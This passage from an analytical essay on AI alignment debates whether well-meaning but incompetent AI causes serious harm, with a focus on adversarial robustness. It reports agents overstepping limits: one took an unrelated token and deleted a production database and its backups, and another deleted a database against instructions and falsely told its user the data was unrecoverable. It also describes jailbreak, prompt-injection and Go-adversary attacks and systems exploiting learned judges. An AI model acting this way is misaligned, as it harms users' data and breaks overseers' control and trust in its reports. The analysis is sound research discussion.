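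Shah doubted that such special training was necessary. In his comment on *Learning with catastrophes*, he suggested that even a fairly weak AI that accepts correction would know enough to avoid catastrophes in practice. This is premise 2 again, and it is plausible where the danger is obvious but less convincing where the system doesn't recognise it, as when the grid agent overloads a line because nobody told it about the wear. Shah still supported research on the problem because stronger guarantees would be better.

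Christiano later described the conditions under which averages are enough. In *Low stakes alignment* (2021), a situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that only average behaviour over a long period counts. Developers can then keep retraining the system on whatever it meets. It may do badly for a while when conditions change, but the total cost of adapting stays small. His formal target is that, over *T* decisions, the system should lose no more than about

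*ρ* × *k* × √*T*

compared with an aligned system, leaving out a constant factor. Here *ρ* is the most that a single decision can cost, and *k* is the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it. If *ρk* is one unit, the total loss over a million decisions is about 1,000 units, or a thousandth of a unit per decision. If one decision can cost a million units, the same formula allows a loss of 1,000 units per decision, and the guarantee is worthless. Mathematicians can prove such bounds for simple learning problems but not for neural networks, where Christiano relies on informal arguments that something similar holds.

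City driving roughly fits the low-stakes description. Each crash is terrible for those in it, but people can compare totals and companies can correct the software, so it makes sense to judge robotaxis largely by their averages. In a later study, RAND recommended allowing driverless cars once they are "just moderately safer" than human drivers, because waiting for near-perfect cars would lead to many thousands of deaths, as Courthouse News reported. The same reasoning would be reckless for an AI whose first serious error could be irreversible.

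Christiano, a leading proponent of the motive-first view, divides the alignment problem roughly into a low-stakes part and the handling of catastrophes, so he treats some worst-case reliability as alignment work. In 2018 he thought the difficulty of achieving it was among the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing methods might prove impossible. But this concern was mostly about malign failures, in which a system competently pursues an unintended goal. He thought it was neither necessary nor possible to eliminate every benign failure, in which a system handles a new situation badly, though he accepted that benign failures could threaten humanity's survival if the stakes were high enough.

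His reason for optimism about malign failures does not apply to benign ones. A system's intelligence comes from training, so a failure that uses this intelligence must involve parts of the system that were active during training. Researchers who can see inside the system might therefore notice the problem before it does harm. A benign failure may consist only of something the system never learned, in which case researchers would have nothing comparable to find.

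## Robustness against adversaries

A Go program that badly misjudges one position in a billion will rarely lose to an ordinary player because of that flaw, but it may lose every game to someone who can steer play towards that position. Adversarial robustness is therefore the hardest test of premise 1.

Ordinary training looks for network settings *θ* that make the average loss *L* on inputs *x* as small as possible. Adversarial training, the standard defence, minimises a different quantity:

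average over *x* of [max over *δ* of *L*(*x* + *δ*, *θ*)]

Here *δ* is any change that an attacker may make to the input. Each training step includes a search for the most damaging change, so the method takes a lot of compute. Developers also have to decide in advance which set of changes to search, and attackers can use changes outside that set.

### A weak player that beats a superhuman program

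The best Go programs seemed likely to be robust. They play far better than any human, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass. They also learn by playing against themselves, so they face an opponent throughout training. An idealised version of this process provably ends in a strategy that nobody can exploit.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an attacker on games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker could find out which moves KataGo's network favoured in any position but could not see the network's internal settings. Their first attacker won by luring KataGo into passing too early, but only when KataGo looked few or no moves ahead. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, this attacker lost all 1,000 games. They then trained another attacker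 against the improved KataGo.

The new attacker makes a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the capture decides the game. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is above 99% for most of the game and often collapses only one move before the capture, too late to be a useful warning to an operator who relied on it.

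KataGo gets stronger as it examines more positions before each move. At 4,096 positions it is much stronger than the best humans, yet the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it. At a million positions the attacker won 82% of 50 games, and at ten million it still won 72% of 50. Extra search helped but was not a practical defence, because examining ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

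The attacker loses to human amateurs, who would have no chance against KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and also won after giving it nine extra stones, an advantage that a professional could expect to win with against anyone. Other people have since used the strategy against several other leading programs. KataGo had been in public use since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

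Superhuman average skill means skill in the positions that usually come up. Two strong players rarely build these rings, so self-play probably gave KataGo little practice with them. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) distinguishes superhuman play from perfect play, which means choosing a best move in every legal position. It studies games such as Connect Four, where a computer can work out the best moves exactly. Go is much too complex for anyone to have expected perfect play from KataGo, but it was surprising that its remaining mistakes included one that a novice can easily learn to avoid.

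### Three defences for KataGo

KataGo's developer had not designed it to resist attacks, so its weakness might have been easy to fix. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. The first, which the developer had already introduced, was to start a small share of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo and an attacker in turn for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program around a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from the type of neural network KataGo uses.

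The first two defences worked well against the attackers that KataGo had met in training. Newly trained attackers beat all three:

| Defence | Positions examined per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with rings (December 2023 version) | 512 | 91% |
| Practice with rings (May 2024 version) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
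| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The attacker with the 91% win rate used a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. All the others still used rings. The attacker that won 81% of its games needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its opponent, but its win rate dropped to 4% when the opponent examined 4,096 positions per move. The defences therefore increased the computing power needed for attacks but did not stop them.

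The nine rounds resemble Christiano's proposal to have a second AI look for catastrophic failures. Go should suit this method unusually well, because the result of each game shows whether an attack has worked. Even so, the defended program did not learn a general rule about rings. Tseng and colleagues think a much larger collection of attacks might be enough, since each known attack took little computing power to stop. Finding the attacks is harder, and took 18 times as much computing power as training the defence.

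### Larger models and longer reasoning

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, so it matters whether other systems become more robust as they grow. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) studied image recognition in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten categories. The best models classify almost all the unaltered pictures correctly. When an attacker may change each pixel very slightly, their best adversarially trained model gets 74% right, which was a record.

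"Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies" predicts that image classifiers' accuracy under attack will level off near 90%, however much computing power developers use. People also score about 90% on the attacked images, because some attacks change a picture of a horse, for example, so much that it no longer looks like one. Flaws in the test may therefore account for about 10 of the 26 percentage points of error in the paper's best model. Removing the other 16 by scale alone would take about 10³⁰ calculations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips of the time.

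*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) is more favourable to premise 1. Across many image models, the success rate of attacks fell by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in model size. But that average includes random disturbances and ordinary image corruption, which are not optimised to fool the model, so it is better evidence about robustness to unfamiliar conditions than about robustness to adversaries.

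*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with between 7.6 million and 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), mostly on classification tasks such as recognising spam. Without safety training, larger models were not reliably more robust. When the models classified film reviews, one attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one of the largest. But when they classified spam, one model was easier to fool than another, despite being more than 50 times as large.

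Adversarial training made models of every size more robust. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computing power to reach a given level of robustness. They were also more robust when the attack moved to a slightly different part of the text, but no model was reliably robust when the attack moved to the beginning.

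Howe and colleagues also found that, for every model they compared, the attacker gains if the developer doubles the computing power it uses for adversarial training and the attacker doubles the computing power it uses for attacks. For example, when the developer doubles its computing power, the attacker might need only 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as much as before to keep the same success rate. However, larger models took more computing power to attack for the same amount used on defence. If that trend continues, defenders of very large models will eventually have the advantage, provided that they do the adversarial training.

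The best evidence that ordinary progress helps comes from OpenAI's *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), which tested two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, with increasing amounts of time to think before answering. Developers already want longer reasoning because it improves results on most tasks, and the researchers added no training against the attacks they tested. On many tasks with a clear right answer, such as arithmetic or answering a question from a web page with planted instructions, attacks succeeded less often as thinking time increased, and in many cases the success rate fell almost to zero. Human testers needed an average of 11 attempts to break o1-preview at the lowest reasoning level and about 23 at the highest.

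Longer reasoning helped much less where the rules were ambiguous, because attackers could find requests that the rules did not clearly forbid. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models also benefit from longer reasoning, but that it makes them less robust if attackers can access the intermediate steps. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most in models that are already robust, for example because of adversarial training. Longer reasoning therefore seems to increase the effect of security work more than it replaces that work.

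### Attacks on the leading language models

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports on a public competition in which nearly 2,000 people attacked agents built on 22 leading models. The agents had rules to follow in 44 simulated jobs. Of 1.8 million attempts, more than 60,000 made an agent break its rules, for instance by disclosing someone else's medical records, and every model failed on every kind of behaviour the attackers targeted. Attacks hidden in material the agent read, such as a web page, succeeded 27% of the time, compared with 6% for attacks in the conversation.

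More capable models were somewhat harder to break, but the relationship was weak. GPT-4.5 was much larger and more capable than GPT-4o but not correspondingly more robust. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a 2025 talk, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute showed data, apparently from the same competition, in which differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in robustness.

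Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, describe a later contest with 13 models and 272,000 attempts. A successful attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, usually, leave no sign of it in the agent's reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a very capable model. The correlation between capability and successful attacks was −0.31, but with so few models, that figure is compatible with anything from a strong protective effect to a slight harmful one. Most of the models had reasoning switched off, so the contest did not test the benefit that Zaremba and colleagues had found.

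Larger Claude models did better, with a rate of 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, 1.0% for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% for Opus 4.5. Models from one company probably have similar safety training, so this trend fits Howe and colleagues' finding that larger models learn more from each adversarial example. Across companies, differences in training seem to matter more than differences in ability.

Davies gives a cleaner comparison, because it tests a single model and so holds intelligence constant. His team needed about five hours to get the model to help with biological misuse, but only about ten minutes for other harmful requests, because its developer had put much more work into the biological safeguards. Between two models released six months apart, the time needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours, though his team still got past the safeguards of every model it tried. He attributes such gains to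 targeted investment, for example in separate classifiers that look for harmful exchanges.

Results from 2026 suggest the same conclusion. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI, a research non-profit whose staff also worked on the Go studies, estimated the cost of finding an attack that reliably gets a model to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimate was $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no such attack for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and put the cost above $14,000. It attributes the strongest safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. The estimates assume a low-skilled attacker who combines known methods, so an expert might spend less.

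Newer models are not always safer. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), automated attacks succeeded on 2.7% of harmful requests for Claude Fable 5, 5.8% for the less capable Opus 4.8, and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, the newest of the three.

Leading models have become harder to break, as premise 1 predicts. But most of the improvement seems to have come from people working specifically on security, which counts against premise 3.

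### Whether losing to an adversary is incompetence

KataGo's defeats are failures of competence, because it was trying to win throughout. An agent that obeys a planted instruction is harder to classify. Suppose it reads H's email, finds a hidden request to forward H's bank statements, and sends them. This is a failure of competence if the agent thought the request came from H, as with the assistant who bought apples, but a failure of motivation if the text changed what the agent was trying to do. The attacker gets the statements either way, and the agent's behaviour may not show which failure occurred.

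According to Zaremba and colleagues, a model that follows safety rules under attack must be able to tell instructions apart from other text, know the rules, and apply them to cases unlike those in its training. The experiments with longer reasoning concern only the last of these abilities. People must also write adequate rules. If an attacker finds a request that the rules don't cover, even a perfectly competent model may give a harmful answer.

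A defender of the argument could treat adversarial attacks as a security problem, much as Google DeepMind's plan separates misuse from mistakes. This classification is reasonable, but it limits premise 1 to failures that nobody is trying to cause. Attackers also benefit from progress in AI. Davies reports that whenever defences improved, his team developed more sophisticated attacks, so the level of competence a system needs keeps rising.

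### Optimisation as the adversary

A training process can act as an adversary. The program that beat KataGo came from training that rewarded wins against a fixed network. Developers do something similar when they train an AI system to score highly with a learned judge, a second network that predicts how people would rate each answer. If the judge overrates some kind of bad answer, training pushes the system towards it, even though nobody intended an attack. Shah's and Millidge's warnings about flawed targets and weak judges both describe this process.

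Suppose a judge rates answers correctly except for one in 10,000, a bad answer that it scores above every good one. If a system gives one random answer, the chance that it is bad is 0.01%. If the system generates 100 answers and picks the one with the highest score, the chance is about 1%. With 10,000 answers it is 63%, and with 100,000 it is almost 100%. If developers make the judge ten times as accurate while the system considers ten times as many answers, the chance hardly changes. A judge can therefore become more accurate on average without making the chosen answers any better.

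More search made KataGo harder to beat because its search follows the exact rules of Go, so looking further ahead can reveal a coming capture and correct the network's mistake. A system that searches for the answer its judge rates highest has no such check unless something outside the judge, such as a code test or a human reviewer, can show that the answer is bad.

The judge's mistakes can also affect the system's goals. The household robot that learned to have its owner see a tidy house could have learned that goal from a judge that scored photographs of the room. The judge's failure of competence would then have caused the robot's failure of motivation. Developers could retrain the judge on the mistakes they find, but new attackers kept finding new weaknesses in KataGo after similar repairs. Unlike KataGo's defenders, though, the developers control the attacker, so they can stop training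 before the system learns to exploit the judge, if they can tell when to stop.

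## How much harm a well-meaning mistake can do

The argument for concentrating on motivation can survive a stubborn failure rate if the remaining failures do little damage. That is premise 2, and proponents have mostly defended it as a judgement about what incompetence is like. It helps to separate the quantities involved:

expected harm = exposure × failure rate × severity

Exposure is the number of occasions on which a failure could do harm, the failure rate is the share of those occasions on which the system fails, and severity is the average harm per failure. Suppose a company replaces an older system with a better one and, because it is better, uses it more widely and for more important work:

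| | Older system | Newer system |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1,000 tasks | 20,000 tasks |
| Failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Severity | $100 | $500 |
| Expected harm | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Expected harm has risen tenfold even though the failure rate has fallen tenfold. The failure rate would have had to fall a hundredfold to keep expected harm constant. The cost per task has halved, from $1 to 50 cents, so the company may be right to switch. But anyone deciding how much effort to put into preventing mistakes should look at the total expected harm.

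Rabanser and colleagues use part of this formula in their safety score. They multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity of the violations, then subtract the result from 1. A mild violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a serious one as 1. On the airline tasks, serious violations were rare, and the most common violation was a wrong charge or refund. This is some of the most direct evidence for premise 2 in current agents, though a simulated airline desk offers few opportunities for disaster. The scale also stops at 1, so a serious violation counts the same as one a thousand times worse.

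### Why exposure and severity may grow

People give more work, and more important work, to systems they trust. An assistant that misunderstands H's taste in fruit wastes a little money on apples. If H is pleased with the shopping and lets the assistant manage the family savings, a similar misunderstanding could cost far more. Rabanser and colleagues recommend that reliability requirements rise with an agent's autonomy, which would offset this, but a falling failure rate doesn't ensure that operators will raise them.

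People also tend to get worse at catching a machine's mistakes as the machine improves. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate the routine work and leave a person to watch for the rare failure, but people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and their skills fade when they seldom use them. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of mistakes when one result in ten is wrong, but only 20% when one in a thousand is. The system's failure rate has fallen a hundredfold, but the rate of mistakes that get past the reviewer has fallen only about twelvefold, from 1% to 0.08%.

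Copies of one model can also make the same mistake at the same time. Suppose 10,000 hospitals each use a copy of one model, and each copy has a one in 10,000 chance per day of making a harmful error. If the errors are independent, about one hospital a day has a problem and its neighbours can help. If the errors are perfectly correlated, nothing happens for 27 years on average, and then every hospital has the problem on the same day. The average number of errors is the same, but each error does more harm because no hospital is free to help another. Ordinary software already fails like this. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. However, shared software can also be fixed everywhere with a single correction.

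### The Boeing 737 MAX

A July 2026 LessWrong post cited the Boeing 737 MAX as an example of an aligned system that killed people. The aircraft handled differently from earlier 737s when its nose was high, so Boeing added a control system called MCAS to push the nose down in those conditions. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, a sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high, and MCAS pushed it down. The pilots had not been properly trained to stop the system, and 346 people died.

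Nobody disputes that sequence, only what to call it. The post argues that MCAS did what its designers intended, given the information it received, and was therefore aligned in Christiano's sense. It concedes that the aircraft as a whole, including its sensors, was not aligned. One commenter replied that on this definition almost any machine is aligned, including a car that kills someone. Another pointed out that doing what designers programmed is different from doing what they wanted. A third thought MCAS simply lacked what Hubinger calls capability robustness.

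The example is weaker than it looks as a case of good motives, because MCAS was too simple to have motives, and Christiano's definition does not clearly apply to such systems. The post also understates the designers' responsibility when it treats the crashes as largely bad luck. The aircraft had two sensors for the angle of its nose, and MCAS relied on one at a time. A more capable system might have compared the two, or treated the pilots' repeated efforts to counteract it as a sign that something was wrong.

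The case fits premise 1 rather well, since more competence would probably have prevented the crashes, but it counts against premise 2. The harm was large because Boeing had given a simple program power over the aircraft's tail, in an industry with some of the strictest safety practices. The mistake was also correlated, because every 737 MAX carried the same design. The fleet kept flying for more than four months between the crashes.

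### Two deleted databases

In 2025 an AI agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's live production database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite this among several cases in which an apparently capable agent failed in use. The agent also told the customer that the data could not be restored, but he found that it could.

A similar case from 2026 is better documented. PocketOS, a small company, makes software that car rental firms use for bookings and payments. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane, describes how a coding agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. The agent was Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When it ran into a problem with its credentials, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud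 provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command. Nine seconds later the production database was gone, along with the backups that Railway kept on the same volume. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page dates the deletion to 24 April.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of who they were. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and began rebuilding the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that the data was later recovered.

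Accounts agree less about who was at fault. Crane mainly blames Cursor, which had advertised protection against destructive commands, and Railway, because he had created a Railway token to manage web domains without knowing it could delete data. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* places more blame on PocketOS for running the agent against live infrastructure instead of keeping it strictly in a test environment. These accounts are compatible if the agent's task was confined to staging but it also had access to live infrastructure.

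It is also unclear whether the agent did this harm unknowingly. When Crane asked it to explain itself, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had broken the rules it was given. This explanation is weak evidence about what happened, though Crane treats it as a confession, because a language model asked to account for an error will produce a plausible account whether or not it matches the process that led to the error. The rule the agent quoted was about destructive *git* commands, which manage versions of code, so deleting a volume broke the rule's intent more clearly than its wording. Ignorance may explain why the agent deleted the wrong data, but it is a poorer explanation for why the agent took a token from an unrelated file to do something nobody had asked for.

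Neither case gives a failure rate, because nobody has counted how often similar agents left the database alone. In both cases, the severity depended mostly on things outside the model. With separate backups, PocketOS would have recovered from the same command in an afternoon.

### The strike on Minab

The role of AI is least certain in the most serious of these cases. During the war on Iran that the United States and Israel began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system, which uses AI, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press accounts blame outdated intelligence and over-reliance on AI, while Palantir denies that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

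If outdated intelligence was the cause, a more capable model would have helped only if it had noticed that the intelligence was old. If people relied too much on the system, the failure was close to what Bainbridge described. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Many people can review targets in parallel, so each review could take longer than that, but at that pace a final human decision could still become a formality, though the public evidence does not establish that it did.

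### A capable agent with one bad assumption

The errors in these cases were crude. In the discussion under Christiano's 2018 post, Shah argued that incompetence leads to small problems. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of AI, objected that a well-meaning agent might be highly competent in every respect but one, and that its mistake could then be a sophisticated plan with catastrophic results.

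In Kosoy's example, an AI called Alpha sincerely wants to help its user. A malicious superintelligence elsewhere, called Beta, can run simulations of Alpha's situation, and Alpha concludes that it is probably inside one. In the simulated world the user would approve of a certain irreversible action, so Alpha takes it. But Alpha is in the real world, where the action is a disaster. Kosoy calls this an acausal attack because Beta never needs any contact with Alpha, and all the damage comes from how Alpha weighs hypotheses about where it is.

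This scenario poses a difficulty for premise 2 even if it is unlikely. A false belief does more harm in a more able agent, because a clumsy agent usually fails at whatever it attempts, while a very able one succeeds at the wrong thing. Kosoy also gave a more ordinary example, a system that infers what people want from their behaviour. If its assumptions about human behaviour are poor enough, it may infer an entirely wrong goal and pursue it well. She asked where the line falls between being wrong about what the user wants and optimising for something unrelated. Shah answered that he would not call such a system aligned, though he admitted that the boundary was fuzzy.

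Shah accepted that a catastrophic plan of this kind was possible in theory but thought it would be "quite surprising", especially if developers were training systems to accept correction. He argued that if Alpha can predict that its user would object to the irreversible action and takes it anyway, it is hard to say that Alpha is trying to do what the user wants. Kosoy replied that Alpha might predict wrongly because the user in the simulated world would agree, and that the real user might agree too after being manipulated. She also thought Shah had conceded her main point, since his argument now required willingness to accept correction as well as good intentions.

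Shah saw no reason to think this failure more likely than an AI that simply pursues the wrong goal, and suggested that the first very advanced systems might not think about simulations at all. He used a puzzle to illustrate his preference for an imperfect but achievable solution. Someone will flip a coin 21 times, and you have to say whether heads or tails came up more often. You can build machine A, which is easy to make but has a 1% chance of misreporting each flip, or try to build machine B, which is perfect but has only a 50% chance of being ready in time. You would be right about 97% of the time with machine A and 75% of the time with machine B, assuming you guess if B isn't ready.

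Shah did not intend the puzzle as a full model of the problem, and it favours his side. Machine A does well because its errors are small and independent, and most of them don't change the majority. Kosoy worried about a single error that corrupts everything after it. If machine A instead had a 30% chance of reversing all 21 reports at once, it would be right 70% of the time and machine B would be the better choice.

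Kosoy's alternative was to prove a bound on how much a system could lose, judged by its user's own beliefs. This also required her to assume that some actions, such as doing nothing or asking the user a limited question, are known to be safe in the short term. Shah observed that any such proof has to assume something about traps (situations from which there is no recovery), for example that the user or the agent already knows where the traps are. Both positions therefore depend on an agent's ability to recognise which actions it cannot undo.

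### What counts as irreversible

Shah had relied on that ability in an exchange with Wei Dai under the same post. He thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to see that it should help people work out their values, and should avoid irreversible, high-impact actions until they had.

Dai asked how the AI could tell which actions are reversible. Every action has some irreversible consequences, if only because time has passed. When people call an action reversible, they mean that they can restore what they care about. An AI that is slightly unsure what people value can avoid actions that would be irreversible under any of the plausible possibilities. If it is very unsure, this rules out almost every action. Dai gave the example of a person who cares only about preventing suffering and fears that space colonisation would spread it. For that person, even a day spent on something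 other than slowing technology might be an irreversible loss.

Shah replied that he meant something more modest, that the AI should roughly continue the status quo and not do things that would seem crazy to a human. Most employees know which decisions need their manager's approval, even though none has a complete theory of the manager's values. Dai did not think asking for approval was a safe fallback either, because people can give bad answers to questions they are not equipped to consider. Shah proposed gradually widening the range of what AI does, and having people refuse anything that seems to have a large impact until they have thought about it at length.

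Another commenter, TurnTrout, argued that an AI can measure impact without knowing anyone's values. The method gives the AI a collection of arbitrary goals and penalises actions that change how well it could achieve them:

penalty for an action = average over *i* of |*Q*ᵢ(action) − *Q*ᵢ(doing nothing)|

Here *Q*ᵢ is how well the AI could still achieve goal *i* afterwards. Suppose it could score 10, 8 and 6 on three goals if it did nothing now. Renaming a file might change those scores to 10, 8 and 5, a penalty of about 0.3. Deleting a database might reduce them to 2, 1 and 0, a penalty of 7, because almost any goal that involves the company's records would become harder to achieve. TurnTrout reported experiments in which even random goals produced the desired caution, and acknowledged that some subtler losses of value would go unnoticed.

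This seems a good answer to Dai for the kind of accident that PocketOS suffered. An agent doesn't need a theory of human values to see that destroying the only copy of something is irreversible. But it does need the facts, because an agent that believes a volume holds only test data will calculate a small penalty and delete the volume. Agents may misjudge what can be undone more often because they lack information than because they lack values, as when Replit's agent wrongly said that the data was lost.

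Dai's objection is stronger for slow changes in which no single step looks drastic. He worried that well-meaning AIs could corrupt people's values by giving them too much power too quickly, or by offering arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He thought this was about as great a risk to humanity's future as badly motivated AI, and put each risk at more than 20% if superhuman AI arrived soon. Christiano agreed the problem was real but guessed that work on it would be about ten times less cost-effective than work on motivation. Neither figure is based on data. But if Dai's estimate is even roughly right, premise 2 is false by a wide margin.

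### How far precautions contain mistakes

Google DeepMind's plan ranks mistakes below misuse and misalignment. It relies on checks on actions, staged deployment, and keeping AI out of roles with extreme stakes to keep mistakes small. The cases above give some idea of how well each precaution works.

Checks on actions look very effective where they exist. Abdelwahab, writing on Railway's blog, explains that someone who deleted a volume from the company's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the programming interface that agents use had no such delay. Railway added one within days of the PocketOS deletion, according to Tom's Hardware. Such a delay works without anyone predicting which mistake an agent will make, and it would have reduced this one to an inconvenience. Although it came only after the accident, the change also supports premise 3, because a cloud company made it to keep its customers,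 without help from AI safety researchers.

Crane concludes more generally that written instructions to a model are advice and cannot enforce anything. He wants confirmation steps that an agent cannot complete by itself, tokens limited to particular operations, and backups stored somewhere else. Engineers already know these measures, but agents now have access to parts of a system that its designers expected careful human programmers to use.

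Staged deployment works if trouble appears early, while exposure is low. The 737 MAX carried passengers for about 17 months before its first crash, so a cautious introduction would have had to last longer than that to catch the fault. A short trial can miss rare failures in this way. Even when a trial on minor tasks gives a fair estimate of the failure rate, it provides little evidence of how severe failures will be once the system moves on to major tasks.

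Keeping AI out of situations with extreme stakes is the precaution that competition threatens most. Shah and colleagues named the military as a likely exception to their view that mistakes will not cause severe harm on their own. Whatever investigators conclude about Minab, the United States was already using AI to help select targets at a pace that left little time to check them.

How much this damages premise 2 depends on what "small" means. In 2018 Shah was comparing mistakes with human extinction, and by that standard every accident described here was small, including those that killed hundreds of people. By the standards of aviation or medicine, they were disasters, and many people would want researchers to work on preventing them. A well-meaning AI could most directly cause harm comparable to extinction by unwittingly building an unaligned successor able to resist any attempt to undo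 the mistake, a possibility Shah and Christiano both allowed for from the start.

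## Competences that developers are not rewarded for

Premise 3 is that developers already have enough reason to prevent serious mistakes. If that is true, safety researchers could leave even those mistakes to other people. There is a good case for this premise. A company whose coding agent breaks things will lose customers to a company whose agent doesn't. Railway changed its interface within days of the PocketOS deletion, and Waymo has commercial reasons to want fewer crashes.

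Shah wrote in his 2018 exchange with Dai that well-meaning AI systems have to be competitive anyway, because otherwise economic incentives will lead people to use badly motivated ones. He hoped that a well-meaning system about as capable as its rivals would also be able to protect people from manipulation by them, though he allowed that defence might be much harder than attack and said he was confused about the topic.

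Both arguments work best for abilities that buyers notice. A system can match its rivals at everything buyers compare and still be bad at things buyers don't compare.

### How much reliability the market supplies

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, relied on the same incentives when he rated ten areas of AI research in 2020. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, he gave research on robustness to distribution shift one out of ten for its usefulness in preventing catastrophes comparable to human extinction. He gave interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, an eight. He scored the neglect of robustness at five for 2015 and three for 2020, and predicted one for 2030. He calls all these scores "entirely subjective".

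Critch expected robustness research to become less neglected because "myopic commercial incentives" push so strongly for robustness, as technology companies cannot release products that stop working when conditions change. He scored its usefulness low because he thought that progress would mostly help companies release more AI sooner, and that researchers in the field seldom think about how their work will affect society.

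A commenter questioned the first of these reasons. Critch seemed to assume that companies release a system once its reliability reaches a fixed level, in which case robustness research changes the release date but not the reliability of what people use. The commenter found it more plausible that companies weigh reliability against other qualities, such as speed. Suppose a system scores five for reliability and five for speed, and both scores rise by a point a year. A company that waits for a total of 14 will release it in two years, with seven points for each. If research immediately adds two points of reliability, the company will release it in one year, with eight for reliability and six for speed, so people get a more reliable system as well as an earlier one.

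Critch replied that he had more or less meant release at a fixed level of reliability, because reliability is the main factor in real decisions about when to release a technology. On his assumption, the company in the example waits until it reaches seven points of reliability. It gets there immediately instead of in two years, but users get the same reliability either way.

Neither of them offered data, and the truth probably varies by industry. But Critch's assumption both supports premise 3 and limits it. If companies release systems as soon as they are reliable enough to sell, those systems will be only as reliable as buyers demand, which may be less than society needs. Elsewhere in the post, Critch calculates that being just 55% sure that a million operations will all avoid some disaster requires being about 99.99994% sure of each. A customer who performs the operation once might accept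 99.99%, but at that level a million operations would produce about 100 disasters.

### Harm to outsiders

The gap between what buyers demand and what society needs is largest when mistakes hurt people who never bought the product, such as pedestrians, who can't choose which company's driverless cars drive near them. Suppose a fix would cost a developer $1 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm, $500,000 of it to the developer and its customers and the rest to bystanders. The fix is well worth making, but a developer that considers only its own and its customers' losses won't make it.

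Law can change this calculation by making the developer pay for the harm, or by keeping unreliable systems off the market, as California did when it barred Waymo's cars from freeways. The European Union's AI Act goes further and requires "high-risk" systems in general to be robust. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, these systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle. Their instructions for use must state how accurate they are.

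The same article requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those arising from interaction with people or other systems. Developers may meet this requirement with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, they must limit feedback loops in which its biased outputs influence its later inputs. Systems must also resist attackers, with measures "where appropriate" against poisoned training data and adversarial examples. The Act's explanatory text, in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, adds that robustness may involve a mechanism for safely interrupting the system.

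Article 15 therefore covers average error, consistency and adversarial robustness by name or almost by name. It doesn't explicitly require a system to recognise when it is likely to be wrong, and it sets no failure rate that developers must meet. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. compared the provisions with machine learning research and found several shortcomings, which they hoped technical standards would help address.

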